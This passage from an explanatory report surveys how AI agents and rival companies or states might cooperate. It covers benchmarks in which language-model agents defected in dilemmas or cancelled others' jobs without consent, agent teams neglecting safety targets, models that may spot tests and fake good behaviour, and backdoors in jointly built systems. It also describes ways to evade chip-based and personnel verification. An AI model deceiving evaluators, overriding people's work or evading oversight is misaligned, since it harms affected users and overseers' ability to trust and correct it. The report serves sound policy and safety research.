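|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
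| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, the modern models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated more often, about half the time in most of the games. Training models to have good intentions evidently did not stop them from following an instruction to maximise points, at least in games they could recognise as games. When a mechanism was in place, the models mostly justified cooperating as a way to maximise their own points.

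Contracts did best partly because the right move was usually obvious once players had accepted one. By contrast, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest. The models were also decent at drafting contracts. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperation a best choice whatever the others did, but in the trust game every model except Claude wrote a workable contract only 50 to 67 per cent of the time. The gap between repetition (0.59 ± 0.14) and mediators (0.70 ± 0.08) is too small to rank them with confidence.

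An average close to 1 can also hide an unequal split. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. That would give a company reason to choose a tougher delegate, and two tough delegates may find it harder to agree.

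The replicator results suggest that competition strengthens cooperation once a mechanism is in place. Without one, competition removes what little cooperation there is. GPT-4o and other poor players tend to disappear in these simulations. But the population included only the same six models, none of them built to find a loophole in a contract or imitate a cooperator, and real competition would reward someone for building a model that does. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under every one of these mechanisms, but so can universal defection, which the models happened to avoid.

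Software in the benchmark collected every payment, so undetected breaches never caused a contract to fail. The benchmark therefore shows that models can use contracts that are certain to be enforced, but not whether anyone can offer such a contract to two governments.

### Why a good record earned so little

Reputation did surprisingly badly, considering how much human trade depends on it. In theory it can sustain full cooperation in all four dilemmas, but the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected in the first round between 50 and 100 per cent of the time, so their new partners soon saw poor records.

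Giving players more information reduced welfare. It was 0.32 when players saw only their partner's own record and 0.23 when they also saw the records of their partner's partners. Shorter records also worked better than longer ones. People may behave similarly, since human players often seem to rely on simple judgements of reputation.

Long histories can damage cooperation between the same two players as well. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports how often models cooperated in repeated dilemmas when they saw between 0 and 80 past rounds, without reasoning step by step. In one dilemma, the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 per cent when it saw 80, while Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, whatever the length. In a different dilemma, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate rose from 0.2 per cent with one round to 99 per cent with three, then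 fell to zero with five. It is hard to see a strategy in these changes, and an agent that changes its behaviour so sharply for no strategic reason would be difficult for a partner to predict, even after careful testing.

### Richer games and hostile players

Each game in CoopEval involves one decision. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a longer game, in which two agents cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of its colour, and each agent starts with 14 chips of one colour and two neutral ones. An agent that reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, for a total of up to 70. Depending on the board, one or both agents need chips from the other.

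The agents could trade chips on the spot or promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. These promises were not binding, so an agent could accept help and then refuse to return it. Wyse and colleagues therefore let the agents negotiate contracts before the first move. One kind turned the agreement into structured data that the game carried out automatically. Another kept the agreement as ordinary conversation, and a separate AI judge read it at each turn to decide whether it covered the move. A third let agents promise a share of their final points.

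Contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. Without them, agents did poorly on boards where only one side needed help. On those boards, the stronger agent can score 70 alone, so it has a reason to help only if the weaker one gives it more than it loses by helping. A leading AI developer bargaining with a laggard would be in much the same position. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the test leaves out the differences in skill that made CoopEval's contracts so uneven.

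In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) attacked the mechanism, which CoopEval had not done. In their simulated market, 18 agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. Making a unit lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and consuming a needed one raised it by 3, so an agent that made two units and swapped both gained 4 in a round. An agent could also accept the other side's goods and deliver nothing.

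Ng and Shen ran eight versions of the market for 200 rounds each and introduced hostile agents in growing numbers, up to 16. The version with a mediator did best. They then replaced the crude attackers with AI agents and rewrote the attackers' instructions six times to find the most damaging attack. That attack cut the honest agents' earnings by 13.3 per cent, and the market recovered.

That is encouraging, though the attackers could only misbehave as traders. The mediator was part of the simulation's software, so they could not hack it, bribe whoever ran it, or give it false evidence about what they had delivered. Two rival states would worry mainly about these attacks. All the honest agents also ran on one model, and a motivated attacker could go well beyond six rounds of rewriting.

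### Do newer models behave differently?

The newest models in CoopEval date from late 2025, and developers have since replaced them. There is some reason to expect newer models to use mechanisms better, because the weakest players in the benchmark, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, caused much of the waste. But the results give no reason to expect that newer models would cooperate without a mechanism.

Reruns of other games have had mixed results. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated an older study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with four newer models from three companies. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and instructions, the agents leaned towards cooperation, as the older models had. The company that made the model predicted the outcome better than any other factor. Populations based on Gemini 2.5 Flash ended in aggressive play in up to 77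 per cent of runs under one set of starting conditions. Populations based on GPT-5.4 Mini ended in cooperation in 70 per cent of runs with one style of instructions.

More capable systems won't necessarily be more cooperative. A company's training choices seem to matter at least as much as the model's generation, and the company can change those choices. Gemini did best overall in CoopEval, so a model that turns aggressive when nothing restrains it may still cooperate very well under an enforceable contract.

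### When the trouble is not cheating

Experiments with more realistic work suggest that temptation is only part of the problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 77 scenarios where several people's requests competed for one resource. In these scenarios, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers queued to add code before a release, patients sought urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends arranged group meals or trips. In some runs, a single AI coordinator served everyone. In others, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another but could not make binding agreements.

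Separate agents did worse than a coordinator in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, against 64 per cent for an Opus 5 coordinator. When the agents could not send messages, they achieved 7 per cent. Larger teams often stalled. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, 66 per cent took some action in teams of four, but only 10 per cent did in teams of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did so, according to the AI judge that labelled these cases.

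When personal assistants shared an order or booking, one user's special request was almost always sent to the agent placing the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues added a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and reran the Opus 5 cases that had failed. The request survived in 73 per cent of them, against 46 per cent when they reran the cases unchanged, and the rule did not require anyone to trust anyone more.

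Other fixes relied on authority. Adding a team leader told to maximise the total value improved results at every team size, and teams of four and eight agents then beat the coordinator. Friends or colleagues might accept such a leader, but rival companies would first have to agree whose values it should maximise, which brings back the bargaining problem.

Even agents that want the same thing may need help dividing the work. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* showed how similarity can support cooperation when both players should do the same thing, but similarity gets in the way when they should do different things. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. Groups running on the model Sol finished 6.0 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.1 when every agent in a group received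 the same number in its prompt, and rose to 7.25 when each received a different number. With different numbers, Gemini groups improved from 5.0 to 7.25, while Haiku groups did not change their choices.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams with a shared goal and no conflict of interest. It compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, on building software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety target was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, but a cost target made that impossible. The teams' software caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and by about 35 for two others. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation,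 Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, only 3 points. Testing one agent is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of its copies will behave.

Much of the difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task came from agents keeping to their own part of the job. Teams ran the complete program on real data less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of it on the news task.

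An AI company that handed its side of a safety agreement to a team of agents could break the agreement in the same way, without any agent deciding to defect. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap in these experiments. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent the authority to change anyone's work to meet them. Even then, teams running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 8 points below a single agent on the news task.

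## How could an AI, a company or a state bind itself to a promise?

CoopEval's software enforced every contract, but rivals outside a benchmark need another way to make a promise hold. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 essay, surveys the options for advanced AI systems that have no authority above them. Companies and states already use several of these methods.

| Device | Why breaking the promise is hard or costly | Where it gives way |
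|---|---|---|
| Law and courts | A court can order payment or seize property | States, and anyone else beyond the court's reach |
| Reputation | A cheat loses future deals | One betrayal may be worth more than all future deals |
| Collateral | A cheat forfeits a deposit | The gain may exceed the deposit, or the holder may be dishonest |
| Self-executing code | A program carries out the terms without asking anyone again | Bugs, and false reports about the outside world |
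| Secure hardware | A chip runs the agreed program and signs evidence of it | Stolen keys, and programs whose behaviour nobody can predict |
| Mediator | The party has handed its decision to someone else | The mediator may take bribes, or the party may take the decision back |
| Jointly built successor | The parties have given up the power to break the promise | Hidden flaws in the successor, and assets that one side kept back |

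An ideal commitment device would express many kinds of promise, work for AI systems of many designs, and cost less than the deals it makes possible are worth. None of the candidates in the essay clearly meets all three tests.

Promises are easiest to believe when a simple automatic mechanism enforces them. The Soviet Union apparently built a system that could launch nuclear retaliation on sensor readings alone, and armies sometimes mobilise troops at such expense that recalling them makes no sense. But such simple mechanisms cannot encode the terms of a detailed trade agreement, and they can go off by mistake, as when odd weather caused near-launches.

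Such triggers suit threats better than promises. More elaborate commitment devices work better for promises, because the other side has to help check them. A kidnapper could hardly get an enforceable contract to kill a hostage, and the hostage's family has no reason to pay for an inspection to confirm that the kidnapper would carry out the threat.

Reputation is an easy way to make a promise credible, but it weakens as the stakes rise. In the safety-test game, a company that skips the test immediately gains 2, then loses 2 in each later round if its rival retaliates permanently. If it gained 100 instead, the losses would take fifty rounds to cancel the gain, and a company that expected to drive its rival out of business would expect no later rounds. Years of honesty in small deals may therefore reveal little about how a party will behave in a large one. A commenter on the essay replies that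 parties can use their early dealings to make important outcomes depend on many small decisions, which keeps honesty worthwhile for longer.

### Money held by code

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronized so that no single owner can alter it. Companies A and B, for example, could use one to enforce their agreement on safety tests.

1. They write the rule. Each company deposits an amount D, gets it back on an agreed date if it kept the test, and loses it otherwise.
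2. Both check the code and send their deposits. From then on, neither can withdraw money except under the rule.
3. On the agreed date, the program looks for a report on whether each company ran its test.
4. The program returns or confiscates each deposit accordingly.

The program can read the ledger, which records balances, dates and signed messages. If the deal is only a swap of two digital assets, that is enough for the program to ensure that both transfers happen or neither does. But the ledger doesn't record what happens in a company's laboratory, so an outside source, which programmers call an oracle, has to supply that information. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that a commitment can be perfectly credible while its inputs are false.

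How good must the reports be? Say the oracle misses a breach with probability m and wrongly accuses an honest company with probability f, and the program destroys any deposit it confiscates. Skipping the test against a company that keeps it brings 5 instead of 3, but it costs (1 − m)D on average, while honesty costs fD. Keeping the test is better only if

(1 − m − f) × D > 2.

A larger deposit can make up for a less accurate oracle, but only to a point. Without the contract, both companies skip the test and get 1 each, so they will join only if false accusations cost them less than the 2 they gain from mutual testing. A deposit can meet this condition and still deter breaches only if f, the share of honest companies accused, is below (1 − m)/2, where m is the share of breaches missed. An oracle that misses half of all breaches must therefore accuse fewer than one honest company in four. Paying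 the confiscated money to the other company would avoid wasting it, but each company would then profit from framing its rival.

Bribery is harder to deal with. A company that skipped the test would pay the oracle up to its full deposit, D, to hide that, so a bigger deposit also allows a bigger bribe. If nine oracles vote, the company needs to bribe only five and can offer each up to D/5. The arrangement is safe only if each oracle would lose more by lying than the company could offer it, and if someone can detect the lie.

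The operators who add messages to the ledger can also cheat. Sun and colleagues describe how operators see traders' orders before they take effect and profit by inserting their own just ahead. An operator might also accept money to leave out a damaging report until the deadline had passed.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways to guarantee a commitment. Cryptography can prove that a program ran as promised, or the parties can watch for cheating and punish it afterwards. Most working systems in 2023 relied on punishment because proofs required too much computation. Punishment fails when the gain from cheating occasionally far exceeds the penalty, and one such case led to a loss of $20 million. The problem would be much worse with a company that thought cheating would win it a decisive lead in AI, since it might willingly forfeit any deposit it could afford.

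A blockchain partly solves the problem of finding an escrow holder that a powerful state cannot bribe or conquer, because no single party holds the money. But a large enough majority of its operators can still undo what a contract has done. In 2016 an attacker exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained about $50 million in cryptocurrency. Most of the people running Ethereum then adopted a revised ledger that returned the money to investors.

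### What a chip's signature proves

Attestation addresses a different weakness, that a company may not be running the program it displays. For example, B might want evidence that A's machine is running the program they agreed on.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer places a secret signing key inside the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When A loads a program into a protected part of the chip, the chip computes a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character of the program.
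3. B sends a fresh random number, so that A cannot replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint together with the random number.
5. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the fingerprint with one computed from its own copy of the program.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a certified key signed a statement identifying that exact program after B asked. To conclude that the program is running, B must also trust that the manufacturer has not copied the keys or certified false ones, and that the engineers left no exploitable flaw. That trust is hard for a state to justify when the chipmaker is based in a rival country, because the rival's government could order a false certificate. A also has physical possession of the machine and could tamper with it. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted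 signing keys from server processors by tapping their memory with equipment costing less than $1,000.

Even a genuine signature covers only one program on one machine at one moment. A could run something else in another building, load a new program tomorrow, feed the approved program false information, ignore its output, or switch the machine off. The parties can close some of these gaps by putting something valuable under the program's control, such as the only key that releases a deposit. Then A cannot get the deposit without running the program.

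If the program is DupocBot, B can read the short text behind the fingerprint and prove when it will cooperate. But the fingerprint of a language model identifies billions of weights, which B cannot interpret to learn how the model will behave. Although adding a hidden instruction to defect would change the model's fingerprint, B could not tell from the two fingerprints which version had the instruction.

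Attestation still helps with language models, because it can show that the model now in use is the one B tested last month. Otherwise, A could pass every test and then swap the model. Attestation doesn't fix weaknesses in the tests themselves, including the chance that the model recognised it was being tested.

If A refuses to show its weights to B, the two could ask a mediator to inspect them. Sun and colleagues warn that the mediator could then sell false reports at little risk, since no other party would have evidence of the lie. With a cryptographic proof that a particular network produced a particular output, A and B would not need to trust a mediator or the chipmaker. In 2023, Sun and colleagues estimated that the extra computing time would be 10 to 20 times the ordinary amount for networks the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Such a proof also doesn't show what the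 network will do with the next input.

### Proving what the software does

For ordinary software, formal verification can supply what attestation leaves out by proving mathematically, in a form a computer can check, that a program has a stated property. Until 2026, the cost of expert labour confined it to a few critical systems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

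The proofs establish narrow properties. They cover 239 test programs built from those libraries and rule out crashes and memory errors for inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They use a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, an open chip design that is less common than the x86 family found in most servers. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux, which Leip's team believes is the first published proof of its kind. Both projects work on the code that the machine executes, so nobody has to trust the compiler, which translates a programmer's text into that code.

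This should help commitment devices, because an escrow contract or the program inside a secure chip is short compared with most software. Rivals could soon be able to prove things about these programs that they now take on trust. A suitable proof might have exposed the DAO's bug.

However, proving that a program never crashes doesn't show that it will pay the right company. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing down what the program should do and modelling its surroundings accurately. Tolmach and Klaus's firm sells verification, but the argument doesn't depend on their authority. It is easy to state exactly a rule like "Release the deposit if nine signed reports arrive and at least five are favourable", but much harder to do so for "Release the deposit if the company took reasonable care". Agreements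 about AI safety will contain many phrases like "reasonable care".

The software underneath a proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes.me, describes tests of a proven version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests exposed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the system that had checked the proof. The proof did not cover the runtime, which is the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

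A language model can run on fully verified software and still break a promise, because that choice comes from its weights. Advances in software verification therefore do much more to strengthen the parts of an agreement that a short, fixed program can carry out than a promise about how a model will use its judgement.

### What if someone could forge the signatures?

Smart contracts recognise their parties by digital signatures, and attestation is also a signature. A large enough quantum computer could forge the most widely used kinds today, so engineers are moving to replacements that should resist one. A leading replacement is ML-DSA, a US standard whose security depends on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard to solve. Some systems already use it to sign software and certificates (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice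 cryptography results*).

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for structured lattice problems of the kind that ML-DSA relies on. With this algorithm, the work needed to solve these problems grows much more slowly with their size than cryptographers had believed. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of several cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks earlier, responded with *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The assessment found that the new attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks to break ML-DSA or its companion encryption standard, ML-KEM, and that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few.

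The gap is so large because the attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured component of a lattice. The standards keep that size small and fixed, and add more components to reach higher security. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers, and other results in the same release strengthened the case for lattices without this structure.

The signatures are safe for now, though CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. This is the second warning of the year. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed lattice signature that no production system used. CIRG advises continuing the move to the new standards and choosing their highest practical security levels. It also recommends combining schemes that use different mathematics, so a forger would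 have to break them all, and designing systems so engineers can replace a scheme quickly.

The last piece of advice conflicts with making a promise unbreakable. If nobody can alter a contract, nobody can repair it once its signatures can be forged, and a forger could empty the escrow. If one side can alter it alone, the other has to trust that side to keep the promise. A natural compromise is to require both sides to approve any change, but a party that had secretly learned to forge signatures could then block the repair.

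### Building a successor together

Two AIs could merge instead of checking each other for ever. Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) compares them to two companies. Companies that trade must bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids this, but the merged company struggles to make its managers and staff serve the owners. Two AIs could build a third that pursued a weighted average of their goals, and give it everything they own. The new AI would have no private interests, so the builders would need to check it only once, during construction. Dai thinks this is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

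In symbols, if U_A and U_B score outcomes by A's and B's goals, the successor maximises

w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B,

where w is A's weight. The weights can have surprising effects. Suppose the successor must divide 1,000 units between the two sides' purposes, and each side's score is the logarithm of its share, so that extra units matter less and less. It then gives A exactly 1,000 × w, which is 600 if w is 0.6. But if each side values every unit equally, a weight of 0.51 is enough to give A everything. Doubling all of A's scores also has the same effect as doubling its weight. The two sides therefore need to agree on a scale as well as a weight, and each has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares.

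Before handing over power, each side would need to verify several things.

- **The goal.** The successor must really pursue the agreed average. If it is a neural network, it has no separate list of goals to inspect, and the builders face the alignment problem again.
- **The construction.** *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation could let one party place backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure. Each side would have to check the training data, the software tools and the chips, including those the other side supplied.
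- **The assets.** If A keeps a secret data centre or a hidden copy of itself, it can compete with the successor after B has given up everything. Reading the successor's code would not reveal this.
- **The order of transfer.** Whoever hands over first is exposed. Transferring power in small, matched steps limits the loss, provided that no single step tips the balance.

The check for hidden assets may be the hardest of these. Dai's argument that one inspection is enough applies to the new AI's design, but this check has to cover everything the AI's builders might have done beforehand.

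Dai also considers minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal. A trusted third party could confirm the changes, and such groups might keep combining until only two remained. At that point, no third party would be left to check the changes.

The 2020 essay on commitment describes a more modest joint project, an arbitrator whose only power would be to judge whether each party meant to keep its promises. If several parties of similar ability built it together, they could be fairly confident that none had secretly biased it. The arbitrator might need to be far more capable than any of them, and even then it might not be able to judge their intentions. Researchers know how the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* connect and still cannot explain most of its behaviour. A commenter objects that researchers have the worm's wiring but not the equivalent of a network's weights,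 whereas an arbitrator could have the weights of an AI it was judging. The arbitrator would also be expensive to run and would have to grow along with the parties. The expense might be temporary if most of the valuable agreements came early.

### Whose promise is it?

All of this assumes that whoever makes the promise controls what happens next, but a company's AI delegate usually does not. The company can retrain the delegate overnight, run a different copy, or move the assets the promise covers to an account the delegate cannot access.

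Economists have studied a similar problem with human agents. A firm might appoint a manager whose only task is to keep it in a market, whatever the cost to profits. A newcomer that hoped to scare the firm off then has less reason to enter. But the appointment works only if the newcomer believes that the owners won't replace the manager once a price war starts to reduce profits.

Agreements involving AI delegates are more believable when they bind the owner's assets instead of the AI's intentions. Money in escrow, for example, stays there even if the company changes its model. A company and its rival could also lock an attested model so that any update requires both signatures.

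Locking an AI into a promise can conflict with safety. People who work on AI risk generally want AI systems to be corrigible, which means that humans can shut them down or change how they work. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argues that a corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with one that was not corrigible, or that answered to different people, because its partner would in effect be merging with whoever controlled it. If merging brings large advantages, owners who keep control of their AI systems may fall behind owners who give it up. Easier coordination would then add to the competitive pressure it was supposed to relieve.

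A contract might let a company shut down its AI delegate at any time but require it to forfeit a deposit if it did so before the agreement ended. The company could then break its promise, but doing so would cost it money, as under most commercial contracts.

Large organisations could get some of the benefits without merging anyone's goals. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, also by Dai, suggests that copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, could run much larger parts of the economy than companies do now. That would reduce the need for promises inside each organisation, but not between rival organisations.

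Companies are easier to bind than AI systems or states, because a court can reach their property. Rivals still have to watch for a company selling its AI model to another firm or moving abroad. A state can repeal the law that made its promise binding. It can also order companies on its territory to break their promises, so a company's promise to a foreign rival is unlikely to hold if its own government wants it broken. A state can bind itself most strongly by placing assets beyond its own reach or by giving up sole control of the thing it promised not to misuse.

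## Can rivals check each other's AI development?

Most ways of binding a rival still depend on someone noticing a breach, and verifying AI development mostly means tracking chips. Advanced chips are easier to track than other inputs because only a few firms can make such chips. Code and data are hard to track because they take up hardly any space, and electricity has too many other uses to be a good guide.

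Two reports cover most of the proposed verification methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and arranged the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Both reports assume a cheater with the resources of a state.

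### What an agreement would need checked

Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and that every model must pass a test of whether it helps with biological weapons before wide release. Each state declares its large groups of AI chips and how it is using them. In Baker and colleagues' proposed framework, the other state must then answer four questions.

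| Question | What a cheat might do |
|---|---|
| Did the declared training and deployment happen as described? | Report 9 × 10^25 operations for a run that used 2 × 10^26 |
| Do the declared models obey the rules? | Declare a model honestly and hope nobody notices that it skipped the test |
| Are the declared chips doing anything else? | Train a second model on chips that supposedly serve customers |
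| Are there undeclared chips? | Build a hidden data centre, or spread chips over many small sites |

Testing a rival's public products would reveal little about its AI development. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests would miss models used only in secret, that an operator might recognise the tests and fake good behaviour, and that a model's answers do not reveal how it was trained. The checker also has to confirm that the model serving the public is the one that passed the test. Attestation could help, but somebody could still run a copy elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest security strong enough to keep a model's weights from leaving a data centre that inspectors already monitor.

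### How often must checks catch a cheat?

Suppose cheating is worth 20 to a state. If the other side catches it, it loses that gain and pays a penalty of 60. With a chance of detection p, cheating brings on average

(1 − p) × 20 − p × 60 = 20 − 80p.

A rival therefore has reason to comply when the chance of detection is at least 25 per cent. Checks can miss most violations and still deter them, provided the gain from cheating is modest. If cheating would bring a decisive lead worth 600, the same penalty would deter it only if the chance of detection were at least 91 per cent.

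Whether checks deter cheating depends on the chance of detecting the cheat's best method. If the checks would catch 80 per cent of false declarations, rule-breaking models and secret uses of declared chips, but only 15 per cent of hidden chips, a cheat would hide chips and come out ahead by 8 on average. Baker and colleagues conclude that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, though a cheat might also combine small violations of several kinds.

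Monitoring will sometimes accuse honest states too. If the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent each month, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46 per cent.

If an alarm led straight to the penalty of 60, an honest state would lose about 28 a year on average, more than it could gain by cheating. Because an honest state could also be punished, the chance of detecting cheating would have to be much higher, about 60 per cent, to make honesty worthwhile.

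Waiting for a second method to confirm each alarm reduces false accusations but misses more violations. Suppose two independent methods each catch half of all violations and each raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of months. A checker who acts on either one catches 75 per cent of violations, but has a 71 per cent chance of falsely accusing an honest state within a year. Acting only when both agree cuts that chance to about 3 per cent, but catches only 25 per cent of violations, which is barely enough.

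A gradual response is better. Baker and colleagues list steps that run from a request for clarification, through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, to a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips or a partial penalty. Most false alarms should be resolved in the early steps. This approach works only if the accused state lets investigators in, so the agreement would have to treat refusal as a breach in itself.

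### Six layers of verification

The table gives the six layers with the judgement of Baker and colleagues on how ready each was in 2025.

| Layer | What would expose a violation | How a cheat might evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Exploit a flaw in the chip, or plant one during manufacture | Some features are common, but probably hackable |
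| Network taps | Data passing between chips that does not fit the declared work | Encrypt the data, or use links that the taps do not cover | Needs new analysis methods, and redesigned hardware for the strongest version |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | More power or time than the declared work needs | Hide a run within the margin of error, or fake the records | Possible to fit to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
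| Whistleblower programmes | A report from an employee | Use a small, loyal and closely watched team | Ready to set up, with uncertain reliability |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict one another | Choose and rehearse good liars | Simple and well tried, with uncertain reliability |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages or hacked computers | Strong counterintelligence | Already in use, though the evidence is hard to share |

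**Security features in the chips.** Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record linking each model to the code and data that produced it. Confidential Computing runs an agreed program on encrypted material, so a checker can test a model without obtaining it. The UK AI Security Institute has used this feature to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy organisation.

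This layer could give the most exact evidence, but the chip that does the work also produces the evidence about it. Chipmakers have a mixed record on security. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Engineers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after the chip is made, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

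**Network taps.** Separate devices avoid part of this problem because both sides can inspect a simple device more thoroughly than an advanced chip and replace it more cheaply. The two states could design the taps together, scan them for hidden parts and keep them off the internet. Full coverage is difficult because some links between AI chips are inside the same sealed package.

One much-discussed design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a secure processor beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record the chip's activity or stop forbidden work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

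Analogue sensors indicate how hard the operator's chips worked, and the operator declares what the chips did. The checker then works out whether the declaration leaves enough chip activity unexplained to hide a violation. To test a declared training run, the checker re-runs randomly chosen segments on a computer that both sides trust and compares the results.

Accounts of computing use are never exact. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An honest operator could have this gap because engineers often repeat calculations to save memory, but so could an operator that was hiding something.

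A state could hide a forbidden training run within the margin of error in records of its chip use. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and if training uses 40 per cent of that, a run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours. A state with a million such chips has 720 million chip-hours a month. If the records are uncertain by 10 per cent, it could hide a run of 10^26 operations every month. If the limit were 10^25, an uncertainty of 1 per cent would be enough to hide a run of that size.

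**People.** The three personnel layers rely on secrets being hard to keep when many people know them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. If 200 people know about a violation and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. With 20 people, it is under 10 per cent. Reaching the 25 per cent needed in the earlier example takes 58 people.

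As AI takes over engineering work, a forbidden project could need fewer and fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest training the AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, and note that whoever removed this training would be one more person who could reveal the violation. Even then, few people would know about the project. Better lie detection would strengthen interviews, but they advise against developing it because governments could abuse it.

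### How the layers cover for each other

To defeat the security features in a chip, a state might have to find a flaw, alter the design or tamper with machines in a data centre. Each of these requires people who might report it. A specialist in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people inside the company would normally know about a change to an existing design. Similarly, a state that built a data centre under water to hide it from satellites would need one of the few contractors that know how to do so.

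Technical layers can catch a violation even when the whole team is loyal, because its power readings may not match its declaration. Two independent layers that each catch 15 per cent of violations together catch about 28 per cent, which is enough for deterrence in the example above.

The weak assumption is that the layers fail independently. If a cheating state limits its project to a few trusted engineers, whistleblower programmes and interviews fail together, and a third personnel layer may add little. If both sides' taps and sensors send their data to analysis computers with the same hidden flaw, those layers also fail together. Six layers therefore provide less assurance than six independent chances of detection. Baker and colleagues think that a state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make much more progress on them, and that the personnel layers could give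 some assurance with little preparation.

### Why inspectors can replace missing technology

Much of the unfinished verification technology is meant to let an outsider check one thing without seeing anything else. If the outsider is allowed to see more, simpler methods are enough. Scher and Thiergart describe this as a trade-off between access and technological maturity.

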